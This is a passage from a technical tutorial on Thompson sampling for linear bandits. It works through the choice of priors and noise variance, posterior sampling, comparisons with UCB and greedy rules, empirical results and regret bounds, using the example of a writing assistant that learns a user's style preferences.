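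$$\mu_t=\Big(\sum_{s}\phi_s\phi_s^\top+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}\sum_s r_s\phi_s,\qquad \Sigma_t=\sigma^2\Big(\sum_{s}\phi_s\phi_s^\top+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The ridge penalty is now the single number σ²/τ², so the mean depends on the two variances only through their ratio. The covariance has an extra factor of σ², so it also depends on their absolute size.

After the first score in the example, 0.8 for draft A with σ² = 0.25, three choices of τ² give these posteriors:

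| τ² | Penalty σ²/τ² | Brevity estimate | Std. deviation, brevity | Std. deviation, warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 10.00 |

With τ² = 0.01, the score barely changes the assistant's estimate. It would take 25 scores averaging 0.8 to raise the estimate to 0.4. With τ² = 100, the estimate nearly equals the score, but about three quarters of the assistant's draws for the warmth weight fall outside the slider's range of −3 to +3.

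Doubling both standard deviations, to τ² = 4 and σ² = 1, leaves the penalty at 0.25 and the brevity estimate at 0.64 but makes the posterior twice as wide. The chance that a draw ranks B above A rises from 28% to 39%. *AdaPrivate-TS* (2026) explicitly separates the width from the estimate. It multiplies the sampling covariance by *v*² and describes *v* as the control on exploration.

Many designers choose a ridge penalty by cross-validation, keeping the value that best predicts held-out scores. That determines the ratio σ²/τ² but not the width of the draws, so the designer still has to estimate σ² or τ² on the scale of the scores.

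### Features and scales as hidden priors

Using the same τ² for every weight is neutral only if the features are on comparable scales. Suppose a programmer measures brevity from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, so draft A becomes (10, 0), but leaves the prior at N(0, I). After the score of 0.8, the assistant predicts 0.798 for A, as it would have with τ² = 100 on the old scale. Multiplying a feature by *c* has the same effect as multiplying its weight's prior variance by *c*², so the programmer must divide that variance by *c*² to keep the same prior over rewards.

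The right prior variance also depends on the number of features. Before any scores arrive, the expected score of a draft has standard deviation τ‖φ‖, where ‖φ‖ is the length of the feature vector. With a hundred features that are each about 0.5, the length is 5, so a prior variance of 1 per weight allows expected scores of −10 or +10 on a slider that ends at 3. Near-duplicate features have a similar effect, because two copies of a brevity feature double the prior variance of brevity's total effect.

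A prior mean of zero also assumes that scores are centered on zero. If the slider ran from 1 to 7, the user's 0.8 would become 4.8. Without a constant feature, the assistant would then estimate the brevity weight at 3.84 and predict 0 for draft B, which is below the lowest possible score. A draw would rank B above A only about once in 4,400 times, so after one ordinary score the assistant would almost never choose B. Subtracting the midpoint of the scale from every score prevents this, as does adding a constant feature whose weight has prior mean 4.

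Centring the features also changes the prior. With a constant feature, the score is least uncertain under the prior for a draft whose other features are all zero, which here means a long, cold reply. Subtracting the average brevity and warmth of past drafts moves the point of least uncertainty to the average draft, whose score is usually easier to guess. The averages must then stay fixed, like the rest of the feature definitions.

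### Where the numbers can come from

The plausible range of rewards is often enough to set a first prior. If a user's average score for a draft rarely falls outside −2 to +2, the designer can treat that range as two standard deviations either side of zero. The expected score then has standard deviation 1, so τ² should be about 1/‖φ‖² for a typical draft. That gives 1 for the writing assistant and 0.04 for the version with a hundred features. The designer can check the prior by drawing a few hundred sets of weights from it and computing the expected scores of real drafts. If many of these scores fall outside the slider's range, the prior is too wide or a feature has the wrong units.

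The designer can estimate the noise variance from pilot scores. If one user rates the same draft 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3 on different days, the sample variance is 0.25, though a reliable estimate needs more than three scores. Scores from different users are unsuitable because they mix differences in taste with noise. The residuals of a regression on one user's pilot scores usually give a larger estimate than repeated ratings, because they include differences between drafts that the features miss. The larger estimate is safer for the learner. If the pilot scores come from the user the assistant will serve, the designer can also update the prior with them and start from the resulting posterior.

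Earlier users can supply a whole prior, including correlations between weights. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, fit each earlier task separately by least squares and combine the results. For *m* users with estimates θ̂ᵢ, and with Sᵢ the sum of φφᵀ over the drafts that user *i* scored, their estimator is

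$$\hat\mu_0=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\hat\theta_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma_0=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(\hat\theta_i\hat\theta_i^\top-\sigma^2S_i^{-1}\big)-\hat\mu_0\hat\mu_0^\top .$$

The subtracted term σ²Sᵢ⁻¹ is the part of the spread that comes from noise in the scores. Suppose each earlier user scored A five times and B five times. Each estimated warmth weight then has a noise variance of 0.25/5 = 0.05. If the estimates have variance 0.35 across users, the prior variance for warmth should be 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30.

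Simchowitz and colleagues chose the actions for this stage uniformly at random. Records from a learner that was choosing the drafts are less suitable, because its choices bias the least squares estimates. With few users, the subtraction can produce a variance of zero or less. A designer should replace it with a positive minimum, because scores cannot change the estimate of a weight whose prior variance is zero.

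### Errors in each direction

A narrow prior is most harmful when its centre is wrong. Suppose a user's true weights are (0.4, 0.8), but the designer, convinced that people dislike gushing emails, gave the warmth weight a prior mean of −1 and a variance of 0.01. Any positive warmth weight is then more than ten standard deviations above the prior mean, so the assistant shows draft A every time, learns nothing about warmth, and loses 0.48 a round compared with draft D. With the same mean and a variance of 1, D would beat A in about one draw in nine even after the assistant had learned the brevity weight, and the assistant would soon correct its estimate using D's scores. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) describes the same failure in general terms. If the prior makes it too unlikely that the best action is best, Thompson sampling explores that action too little,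 and in the worst case the loss per round never shrinks to zero. The usual frequentist guarantees avoid the problem by assuming diffuse priors.

A prior that is too wide makes early choices nearly random, but a single score in a given direction removes most of the excess width in that direction. With τ² = 100, the first score for A cut the standard deviation of the brevity weight from 10 to 0.5. Zhu and colleagues prove that an overly wide prior adds to the regret once and does not multiply the long-run regret. That addition can still be too large for a learner with little time. Simchowitz and colleagues mention a news site that may make only a few recommendations before a new reader leaves. Such a site cannot test five hundred directions in that time, so a moderately informative prior is worth some risk.

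Overestimating and underestimating σ² also have unequal consequences. Suppose drafts A and B are the only options, and many scores have already established that A earns 0.4 on average. The assistant shows B once and gets a 0, although B's true average is 0.8. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about one first score in eighteen is that low. If the designer set σ² to 0.25, the correct value, a draw still ranks B above A 19% of the time, so B is soon shown again. If the designer set it to 0.01, the assistant treats the 0 as nearly exact, and only about one draw in 34,000 ranks B above A.

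Setting σ² too high wastes rounds instead. Suppose the assistant knows that A earns 0.8, and B's scores average 0.4. With σ² = 0.25, the assistant needs six scores for B before fewer than one draw in forty ranks B above A. With σ² = 4, it needs 84. This waste eventually ends, whereas a learner that commits too early may never collect the scores that would correct it.

### How much a wrong prior can cost

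Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how regret depends on the prior in a very small problem with two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and two candidate models of the rewards. The learner gives the true model prior probability *p*. Regret over T rounds is of order √(T/*p*) for small *p* and √((1−*p*)T) for *p* near 1. Ignoring constants, regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,000 when *p* is 0.01 and 10 when *p* is 0.99.

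Liu and Li also constructed problems in which the regret is this large, so neither rate can be improved. In the problem for small *p*, the second action has the same mean reward under both models, so its rewards don't help the learner tell them apart. The first action is slightly better than the second under the true model and slightly worse under the false one. The learner initially picks the first action with probability *p*, so with *p* = 0.01 its first useful observation takes about a hundred rounds on average.

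The proof of the upper bounds uses a general property of Bayesian updating. When rewards follow the true model, the inverse of that model's posterior probability has the same expected value in every round, 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's prior probability. Misleading rewards are therefore unlikely to push the posterior probability far below *p*. If the prior probability is 0.1, the chance that the posterior probability ever falls below 0.01 is at most one in ten.

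These results do not transfer directly to linear rewards. A Gaussian prior gives every θ a probability of zero, which would make √(T/*p*) infinite. Liu and Li assume no structure linking the candidate models, and they leave the linear case to future work. In a linear model, weights close to the true ones mostly lead to the same choice of draft, so the prior probability of that neighbourhood presumably matters more than the probability of a single point. Liu and Li also found the same worst-case dependence, up to logarithms, in the bound for EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that weights competing experts, so the sensitivity is not unique to Thompson sampling.

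A correct and very informative prior can give a regret bound better than any √T rate. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, considered a learner that knows the average reward of the better of two actions and the gap Δ between them, but not which action is which. Its regret is at most Δ + 578/Δ, however long it runs. The constant is loose. With a gap of 0.4, the bound is about 1,445, and a learner that always chose the worse action would take about 3,600 rounds to accumulate that much regret.

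Simchowitz and colleagues covered far more general problems, including linear ones with contexts. They compared Thompson sampling with the true prior against Thompson sampling with a wrong one, averaging over tasks drawn from the true prior. If the average rewards of the actions in a task differ by at most *B*, then over a horizon of *H* rounds the difference in total expected reward is at most

$$2H^2\,\varepsilon\,B,$$

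where ε is the total variation distance between the priors, the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. A similar bound with an extra logarithmic factor covers Gaussian priors.

The bound grows with the square of *H* because the proof multiplies two worst cases. In any one round, the wrong prior changes the learner's choice with probability at most 2ε on average, so over *H* rounds the two histories diverge with probability at most 2*H*ε. If they diverge, the proof assumes the largest possible loss, *B* in each of *H* rounds, and ignores how later scores reduce the influence of the prior. The bound therefore soon becomes useless. Two Gaussians whose means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation are about 0.04 apart, and with bounded priors that far apart, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once *H* reaches 13.

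Some problems come within a constant factor of the bound. Simchowitz and colleagues describe one with many more actions than rounds and no noise. One ordinary action gives a reward of nearly 1, and the others give almost nothing. A special action usually gives almost nothing too, but the exact amount encodes which ordinary action is the good one. The true prior gives the special action a small probability ε of being the best, so a learner with that prior occasionally tries it, identifies the good ordinary action and gets nearly 1 per round from then on. A learner whose prior omits that possibility never tries the special action and keeps guessing. The bound is quadratic in *H* because there are *H* rounds in which to make the discovery and up to *H* rounds in which to use it.

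Simchowitz and colleagues call this prior "rather contrived". In a linear model with half a point of noise, the third decimal place of an email draft's score does not reveal the best reply. Whether Gaussian priors allow a smaller power of *H* is an open question, but a designer need not expect a slightly wrong prior mean to cause a loss near the bound.

### When the noise variance is unknown

Instead of fixing σ², the assistant can learn it along with the weights. The standard choice is a normal-inverse-gamma prior, in which σ² has an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and the weights, given σ², have distribution N(μ, σ²K⁻¹). The matrix K is a precision matrix measured in units of the noise. After a score *r* for a draft with features φ, the update is

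$$K'=K+\phi\phi^\top,\qquad \mu'=K'^{-1}(K\mu+r\phi),$$

$$a'=a+\tfrac12,\qquad b'=b+\frac{(r-\phi^\top\mu)^2}{2\,(1+\phi^\top K^{-1}\phi)}.$$

The first line is the ridge update again, with the initial K as the penalty, so μ doesn't depend on the noise estimate. The second line divides the squared prediction error by the error the assistant should have expected from its own uncertainty, then adds the result to *b*. If *a* is above 1, the posterior mean of σ² is *b*/(*a* − 1). To choose a draft, the assistant draws σ² and then draws θ from N(μ, σ²K⁻¹). Averaged over σ², the weights follow a Student *t* distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

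Setting K = 0.25 I, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5 matches the running example and gives an expected noise variance of 0.25. The score of 0.8 for A had a prediction error of 0.8, and φᵀK⁻¹φ is 4, so *b* becomes 0.5 + 0.64/10 = 0.564. The score of −0.2 for D had a prediction error of −0.584, and φᵀK⁻¹φ is now 2.848. After both scores, *b* is 0.608 and *a* is 4, so the expected noise variance falls to 0.608/3 ≈ 0.20.

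If the user had given D a −3 instead, *b* would have risen to 2.052 and the expected noise variance to 0.68. The standard deviation of the warmth weight would have been 0.96, compared with 0.58 when σ² is fixed. A surprising score can now widen the posterior, but it does so in every direction because all drafts share one σ².

The prior on σ² can also affect how fast regret grows. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (Honda and Takemura, 2013) studies separate actions with Gaussian rewards and unknown variances. With a uniform prior on each variance, Thompson sampling achieves the lowest possible regret growth, logarithmic in T. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard "non-informative" choice that puts more weight on small variances, expected regret grows as a power of T.

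The trouble arises in the rare runs where the first few scores for the best action happen to be low and close together. The learner then infers that the noise is tiny and abandons the action. Honda and Takemura note that the Jeffreys prior performs well outside these runs, but the regret in them is large enough to dominate the average. They conclude that the prior should favour large variances. The priors they studied all correspond to *b* = 0. A positive starting *b* makes variances near zero very unlikely, and in the linear model all drafts contribute to one noise estimate. Both features should make such runs rarer, though the theorem does not cover that case.

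*Only Pay for What Is Uncertain* (2023) analyses an equivalent prior for separate actions and measures Bayesian regret, because a frequentist bound would not show the benefit of good prior information about the variances.

### Priors learned across tasks

A company with thousands of past users can treat each user as one task and learn the prior from all of them. Simchowitz and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated linear problems with six features, six actions and twenty rounds per task. The true prior had mean 1 and variance 0.1 for every weight, with some strong correlations. The learned prior soon outperformed a fixed N(0, I), which had the wrong mean and ten times the right variance, and it eventually matched a learner that was given the true prior. The learning curves somewhat overstate the estimator's performance because each point uses the number of exploratory tasks that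 turned out best there.

Learning the prior's covariance takes much more data than learning its mean. In a second simulation, with six separate actions, learning only the mean performed much worse than using the true prior, while learning the covariance as well nearly closed the gap after 5,000 exploratory tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues' guarantee for separate actions requires a number of tasks that grows with the fourth power of the number of actions, or with the square if the covariance is known. With fewer tasks, a common precaution is to widen the learned covariance. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) adapts this widening from bandits to reinforcement learning, where it learns both the mean and the covariance of the prior.

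A single Gaussian prior may also have the wrong shape. If half the users love brevity and hate warmth, and the other half do the opposite, a Gaussian fitted to both groups is centred on users who don't care about either. *Online Posterior Sampling with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) replaces the Gaussian with a diffusion model, a generative model that produces samples by removing noise step by step, and gives an approximate method for sampling from the resulting posterior for linear rewards.

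In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) do not use reward weights. They train a sequence model on past tasks to predict the next outcome from earlier outcomes and from text such as a news headline. To choose an article, the system generates all the outcomes it has not yet seen, one after another, and picks the article with the highest average in the completed record. Generating only the next outcome would not work, because its prediction does not show how much that outcome would reveal about later ones. For example, a fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same unknown side give the same prediction for the first toss, but that toss determines the later ones only for the second coin.

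Cai and colleagues prove a bound on Bayesian regret that depends on the model's prediction loss on past data, so a designer can estimate the quality of the learned prior before deployment. Over long runs, this guarantee is weaker than the one for a diffuse prior. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* gives a related bound in which the penalty per round for an imperfect model does not shrink as the number of rounds grows.

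A designer with a few plausible priors and no past tasks to learn from can let the learner choose among the priors as scores arrive. *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (2025) bounds the regret of this approach for Gaussian processes, which are distributions over reward functions. One term of the bound grows linearly with the number of candidate priors, and most others grow with its square root, so a short list of quite different priors is better than a long list of similar ones.

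## Sampling weights and choosing an action

To choose a draft, the assistant draws one set of weights from the current posterior N(μ, Σ) and shows the draft that scores highest under them.

### Drawing the weights

The program generates a vector *z* of *d* independent standard normal numbers, multiplies it by a matrix *S* that satisfies SSᵀ = Σ, and adds the mean:

$$\tilde\theta=\mu+Sz,\qquad a_t=\arg\max_a\ \tilde\theta^\top\phi_t(a).$$

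The draw has mean μ because *z* has mean zero, and its covariance is SISᵀ = Σ. Many matrices *S* satisfy SSᵀ = Σ. *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* (Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári, 2026) uses a symmetric square root, while the pseudocode above uses the inverse of Lᵀ. The two choices turn the same *z* into different weights, but the weights have the same distribution.

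In the running example after two scores, μ is (0.567, −0.486). Suppose z is (−0.6, 1.5). Solving Lᵀx = z gives x = (−0.495, 0.868), so the sampled weights are (0.072, 0.382). These weights give expected scores of 0.07 for A, 0.38 for B, 0.27 for C and 0.35 for D, so the assistant shows B, even though B has the lowest posterior mean of the four. With z = (0.3, −0.4), the weights would have been (0.754, −0.717) and the assistant would have shown A. Either way, the assistant then discards the sampled weights and updates the posterior with only the user's score.

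Two programming errors are easy to make here. The first is solving Lx = z instead of Lᵀx = z, which gives the warmth weight a variance of 0.364 instead of 0.335. The program still runs and its choices look reasonable, but you can detect the mistake by checking the covariance of ten thousand draws. The second is sampling a score instead of an expected score, by adding noise with variance σ² to each draft's value. Russo and colleagues warn against the equivalent mistake for rewards of 0 or 1. The added noise never shrinks, so with σ² = 0.25, an assistant that knew the weights exactly would still pick the worse of two drafts whose expected scores differ by 0.4 in 29% of rounds.

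### Each draft's chance of selection

Thompson sampling shows each draft with the posterior probability that it is the best one, a property called probability matching. For each draft there is a region of weight space in which that draft is best, and the assistant shows it whenever the draw lands there. Since the draw comes from the posterior, this happens with probability

$$P(a_t=a)=\int \mathbf 1\Big[\theta^\top\phi_t(a)=\max_b\theta^\top\phi_t(b)\Big]\,p(\theta\mid r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})\,d\theta .$$

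The right-hand side is also the probability, given the scores so far, that the true weights lie in the region. The program doesn't have to compute the integral, because it needs only one draw to choose an action.

If only drafts A and B are available, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), A is best when θ₁ − θ₂ is positive. This difference is Gaussian with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance Σ₁₁ + Σ₂₂ − 2Σ₁₂. Writing F for the standard normal distribution function, the probability of showing A after one score is

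$$F\!\left(\frac{0.64-0}{\sqrt{0.2+1}}\right)=F(0.584)\approx0.72,$$

and after two scores it is

$$F\!\left(\frac{0.567+0.486}{\sqrt{0.185+0.335+0.200}}\right)=F(1.24)\approx0.89.$$

The score for D widened the gap between the means from 0.64 to 1.05 and cut the standard deviation of the difference from 1.10 to 0.85. Both changes lowered the assistant's chance of trying B, which fell from 28% to 11% without any schedule for reducing exploration.

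When all four drafts are available after two scores, Thompson sampling has about an 86% chance of showing A, 7% each for B and D, and zero for C. If the drafts are plotted by their features, C lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and D, and a linear function over a triangle is always highest at a corner. No weights make C the single best draft, so Thompson sampling never shows it, however informative its score might be.

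### Why all drafts share one draw

A program could instead draw each draft's expected score separately, with the right mean and variance, but this would lose the correlations between drafts. For A and B after two scores, separate draws would omit the 0.200 from the variance above and show A 93% of the time instead of 89%. Jeunen's formula for choice probabilities also assumes independent draws, so the covariances must be added to it when drafts share weights.

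The error grows when several drafts resemble each other. Suppose the assistant generates ten copies of B alongside A. Under one joint draw, all ten copies have the same expected score, so the chance of showing any of them is still 11%. With a separate draw for each copy, B has ten chances at a high score, and one of the copies is shown about 38% of the time. Separate draws would therefore push the assistant towards whichever style the language model repeats most in its drafts.

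### Other rules on the same posterior

The ε-greedy rule shows the draft with the highest posterior mean, as the greedy rule does, but picks a draft at random in a fixed fraction ε of rounds. An upper confidence bound rule shows the draft with the highest value of

$$\mu^\top\phi+\alpha\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma\phi},$$

where α sets how many standard deviations it adds. With only A and B available, ε = 0.1 and α = 2, the four rules treat B as follows.

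| Rule | Chance of showing B after one score | After two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | 5% | 5% |
| UCB | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 28% | 11% |

After one score, UCB with α = 2 picks B, because its bound is 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 and A's is 0.64 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.53. After two scores, the bounds are 1.43 for A and 0.67 for B, so UCB picks A. It would pick B again only if α were above 7.

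Russo and colleagues use three actions to show the difference between an uncertain option and one known to be poor. The first action has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in two of five. The second has almost no chance of being best. The third is probably worse than the first, but five trials are too few to be sure. Thompson sampling picks the first, second and third actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A greedy learner ignores the third action, perhaps forever. An ε-greedy learner tries the second and third equally often, so half of those trials yield no useful information. A UCB rule that adds two standard deviations picks the third action every time until its bound falls below the first's.

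Greedy choice is UCB with α = 0. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues, 2026) reports that greedy choice is known to succeed in contextual problems only when the contexts are diverse enough to provide the exploration. The paper also constructs a problem on a two-dimensional polygon of actions in which any sufficiently small positive α has a constant probability of losing reward in every round forever. If the action set has a smoothly curved boundary, as a ball does, any fixed α above zero makes the average loss per round shrink to zero. A short list of drafts resembles the polygon because only drafts at the corners can score highest.

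### Large sets of actions

A sampled θ needs about *d* multiplications per draft, and the UCB bonus needs about *d*². The difference starts to matter with thousands of drafts, but all these rules take negligible time with four.

Thompson sampling has a larger advantage when there are too many actions for the program to list. Suppose the assistant assembles a reply from 30 slots, each with two possible phrasings, which gives more than a billion possible replies. Each phrasing adds its own amount to the expected score. Once the assistant has drawn its weights, it can pick the better phrasing in each slot separately, which takes 30 comparisons. UCB cannot split the problem this way, because the square root in its bonus depends on all 30 choices together.

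In each round, Thompson sampling maximises one linear function over the available actions. Efficient methods exist for this when the actions form a convex set, and for some combinatorial problems such as finding the shortest route. Agrawal and Goyal point out that the standard UCB-type algorithms have to solve an NP-hard problem each round, even when the action set is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon.

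Kitamura and colleagues propose a compromise that solves the linear problem twice, once with the noise vector *z* and once with −*z*, and keeps the action with the higher sampled value. This makes the learner optimistic on average, like UCB, but requires one extra maximisation. In their simulations, the method did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling by a roughly constant factor until they reduced the scale of the noise.

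### The early evidence from advertising and news

Much of the renewed interest in the method came from Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*. Their advertising test used real page visits and a pool of 66,373 real ads, but simulated the clicks. Each hour about 13,000 visits arrived, with an average of 1,364 eligible ads per visit, and the learner updated a logistic model of click probability at the end of the hour. Over four days, the rules fell short of the best achievable click rate by these amounts:

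| Rule | Best setting tried | Worst setting tried |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.72% | 4.45% |
| UCB | 4.14% | 4.99% |
| ε-greedy | 4.98% | 5.22% |
| Greedy | 5.00% | – |
| Random ad | 31.95% | – |

Standard Thompson sampling scored 3.81% without tuning, and halving the standard deviations of its draws gave the best result. Greedy choice did surprisingly well, and Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing visits produced some exploration without deliberate randomization. Randomly chosen ads performed so badly that the ε-greedy rule gained almost nothing from exploring.

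Thompson sampling did better in this test, but under good conditions. The simulated clicks came from a logistic model of the same form as the one the learners fitted, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

Chapelle and Li tested the rules on real clicks on news articles. For a week in June 2009, Yahoo! showed randomly chosen articles to a random fraction of its front-page visitors, which produced more than 34 million records. Chapelle and Li replayed these records to estimate the click rate each rule would have achieved. The pool held about 20 articles at a time, and each article had its own set of 21 weights. UCB worked well when the learner updated every ten minutes but got worse with longer delays. With hourly updates, Thompson sampling was significantly better than the other rules.

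A separate simulation, with ten changing items and a million rounds, shows the effect of delayed feedback. With immediate feedback, total regret was 9,105 for Thompson sampling and 24,145 for UCB. With feedback only every 1,000 rounds, it rose to 59,256 for Thompson sampling and 226,220 for UCB.

### Later comparisons

Some of UCB's poor results come from its settings. Russo and colleagues simulated a learner that recommends 100 items out of 1,000 for 20,000 rounds. Average regret was about 72 for Thompson sampling and 1,223 for a standard UCB rule, which computed a bound for each item and scored each list as if every item were at its bound. Tuning the width of the bounds for this problem reduced UCB's regret to 115. In a smaller version with 10 items out of 50, tuned UCB had lower regret than Thompson sampling, 160 against 183. A designer who can run thousands of simulations beforehand may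 therefore do as well with UCB, but the writing assistant gets only one run with each new user.

No method consistently wins in more recent tests. Kitamura and colleagues ran 250,000 rounds on route-finding problems with 15 to 25 features and averaged the results over 50 runs. Sampling from the unwidened distribution had much lower regret than sampling from the wider one that the standard worst-case proofs require. But when the action set was a ball, UCB beat their closest imitation of UCB by a substantial factor, and the imitation performed about as well as unwidened Thompson sampling.

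*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) compared standard Thompson sampling with a variant that gives extra probability to weights predicting high rewards, using eleven benchmarks. The variant generally did better in linear and logistic problems, where accurate posterior samples were available. It tended to do worse with neural networks, and in several cases its performance collapsed while the standard method remained competitive.

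### Where the rule is a poor fit

Exploration helps only if enough rounds remain to use what was learned. If the user's next email is the last, the assistant should show A, but Thompson sampling would show B 11% of the time and lose about 0.11 points on average. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler at a slot machine with many arms who must leave when his friends finish their game. If he expects fewer plays than there are arms, he does better by staying with the best arm he has found. Switching to UCB would not solve the problem, because, as *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) points out, rules of that type usually begin by testing every action once.

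One alternative for short horizons is the knowledge gradient, which values a trial by the expected increase in the highest posterior mean after one more score. After the first score in the example, showing B lowers the expected score by 0.64 points, but the result would improve each later choice between A and B by about 0.12 points on average. The trial is therefore worthwhile if at least six more emails are coming. After the second score, the expected loss is 1.05 points and the improvement only 0.007, so the trial would be worthwhile only with well over a hundred more emails to come. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) proposes another alternative, which looks for an action close enough to the best and stops exploring for a slightly better one.

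A designer may instead want to find the best draft regardless of the scores earned during the search, as in a trial before launch. Thompson sampling then shows the current favourite too often. Twenty more scores at the assistant's present rates, 18 for A and 2 for B, would reduce the standard deviation of the difference between the two drafts from 0.85 to 0.32, while ten scores for each would reduce it to 0.22. Top-two Thompson sampling corrects for this by showing the winner of the first draw only about half the time. Otherwise, it keeps drawing until a different draft wins and shows that one.

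Some actions are worth trying only for the information they provide, like the special action in Simchowitz and colleagues' example. Russo and colleagues point out that if such an action can never be the best, Thompson sampling never takes it and has to test the others one at a time. Information-directed sampling would take the informative action first, because it weighs the expected loss from each action against the information gained.

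Thompson sampling also has no built-in safeguard against bad outcomes. If a cold or gushing reply could lose a client, an 11% chance of showing B may be unacceptable, however informative its score would be. The designer can remove risky drafts before the draw, for example by requiring that the posterior mean minus two standard deviations be at least −1. After two scores, this rule excludes B, whose bound is −1.64, but keeps D, whose bound is −0.91. Scores for D still provide information about warmth, so good ones could make B eligible again. Conservative bandit algorithms instead apply the limit to total reward, exploring only while it stays above a set fraction of what an existing default would have earned.

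## Regret when the prior and noise model are right

Bayesian regret is an average over users, so a theorem about it needs a distribution over users' tastes. The theorems in this section assume that the true weights θ are drawn from the assistant's prior, N(μ₀, Σ₀), and that scores have Gaussian noise around θᵀφ with the same variance σ² that the assistant uses.

Under these assumptions, the posterior describes how the true weights are distributed among users who gave the same scores to the same drafts. Suppose a company's users have tastes distributed as N(0, I). Among users who gave draft A a 0.8 and draft D a −0.2, the true weights follow the posterior from the worked example, so about 80% of these users dislike warmth.

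### Regret as overestimation

Thompson sampling's draw θ̃ comes from the posterior. Given the history, the true weights θ have that distribution too, so the draw and the truth are two independent samples from it. Zhu and colleagues use this to rewrite the expected regret of a single round. Let φₜ be the features of the draft the assistant shows, and let 𝔼ₜ be the average given the history so far. The shown draft is the best one under the draw, so its sampled value θ̃ᵀφₜ equals the maximum of θ̃ᵀφ over all drafts. Adding and subtracting that value gives

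$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max_a\theta^\top\phi(a)-\theta^\top\phi_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max_a\theta^\top\phi(a)-\max_a\tilde\theta^\top\phi(a)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_t\big[(\tilde\theta-\theta)^\top\phi_t\big].$$

The first term on the right is zero because θ and θ̃ have the same distribution, so their maxima have the same average. That leaves the second term, the average amount by which the draw overestimates the shown draft. The argument also holds when the available drafts change from email to email, because both maxima are over the same list.

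The rewritten regret depends only on the draft about to be scored, not on the best draft, which the assistant may never have shown. If the expected regret is high, the assistant must be uncertain about the draft being scored, and the score will reduce that uncertainty.

When only drafts A and B are available and the difference between the two weights has posterior mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the expected overestimation, and therefore the expected regret, is *s* times the standard normal density at *m*/*s*. This gives 0.56 before any score, 0.37 after A's score and 0.16 after D's. A greedy choice in that last round would have an expected regret of only 0.04.

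### Separating estimation error from uncertainty

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds an inner product by the product of two lengths. Measuring the lengths with the posterior precision Λ and its inverse Σ gives

$$(\tilde\theta-\theta)^\top\phi_t\;\le\;\sqrt{(\tilde\theta-\theta)^\top\Lambda(\tilde\theta-\theta)}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\phi_t^\top\Sigma\phi_t}.$$

The first factor is the distance between the draw and the truth, measured in posterior standard deviations. The second, *s*ₜ, is the posterior standard deviation of the shown draft's expected score.

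As scores arrive, the draw gets closer to the truth, but the posterior standard deviations shrink at the same rate. The square of the first factor therefore averages 2*d* in every round, so all the improvement over time comes from *s*ₜ.

But the first factor is random, and it might be largest when *s*ₜ is also large. Zhu and colleagues therefore choose a cap β high enough that the factor has probability at most 1/T² of exceeding it in any of the T rounds. For ten features and 10,000 rounds, β is about 21.5, while the factor is typically about √20 ≈ 4.5. The rare runs that exceed the cap add at most $r\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}$ to the total regret, where Tr(Σ₀) is the sum of the prior variances and *r* is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors, not a score. The rest of the regret is at most β times the expected sum of the *s*ₜ.

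### The elliptical potential lemma

The elliptical potential lemma limits how large that sum can be. The assistant cannot keep showing drafts it is very uncertain about, because every score removes some of the uncertainty.

The effect is easiest to see with a single feature that always equals 1. If the prior variance is τ², then after *t* scores

$$s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\tau^2+t/\sigma^2}}.$$

With τ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the standard deviations in successive rounds are 1, 0.45, 0.33, 0.28 and so on. Over 10,000 rounds they add up to about 100. The later terms are close to σ/√*t*, so the sum over T rounds is close to 2σ√T, which explains the √T in the regret bounds.

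Now suppose the prior is a hundred times as wide, with τ = 100. The first term is 100, the second is 0.50, and the rest barely change. The sum rises from 100 to 199, almost entirely because of the first round.

With several features, the posterior is an ellipsoid-shaped cloud, and the determinant of Λ grows as the cloud's volume shrinks. Each score multiplies the determinant by 1 + *s*ₜ²/σ². In the worked example, the score for A multiplied it by 5 and the score for D by 3.848, which gives the 19.24 computed earlier. Feature vectors of limited length can only increase the determinant so far. If λ is the largest prior variance in any direction, then

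$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\Big(1+\frac{s_t^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)\;\le\; d\,\log\Big(1+\frac{r^2\lambda T}{d\,\sigma^2}\Big).$$

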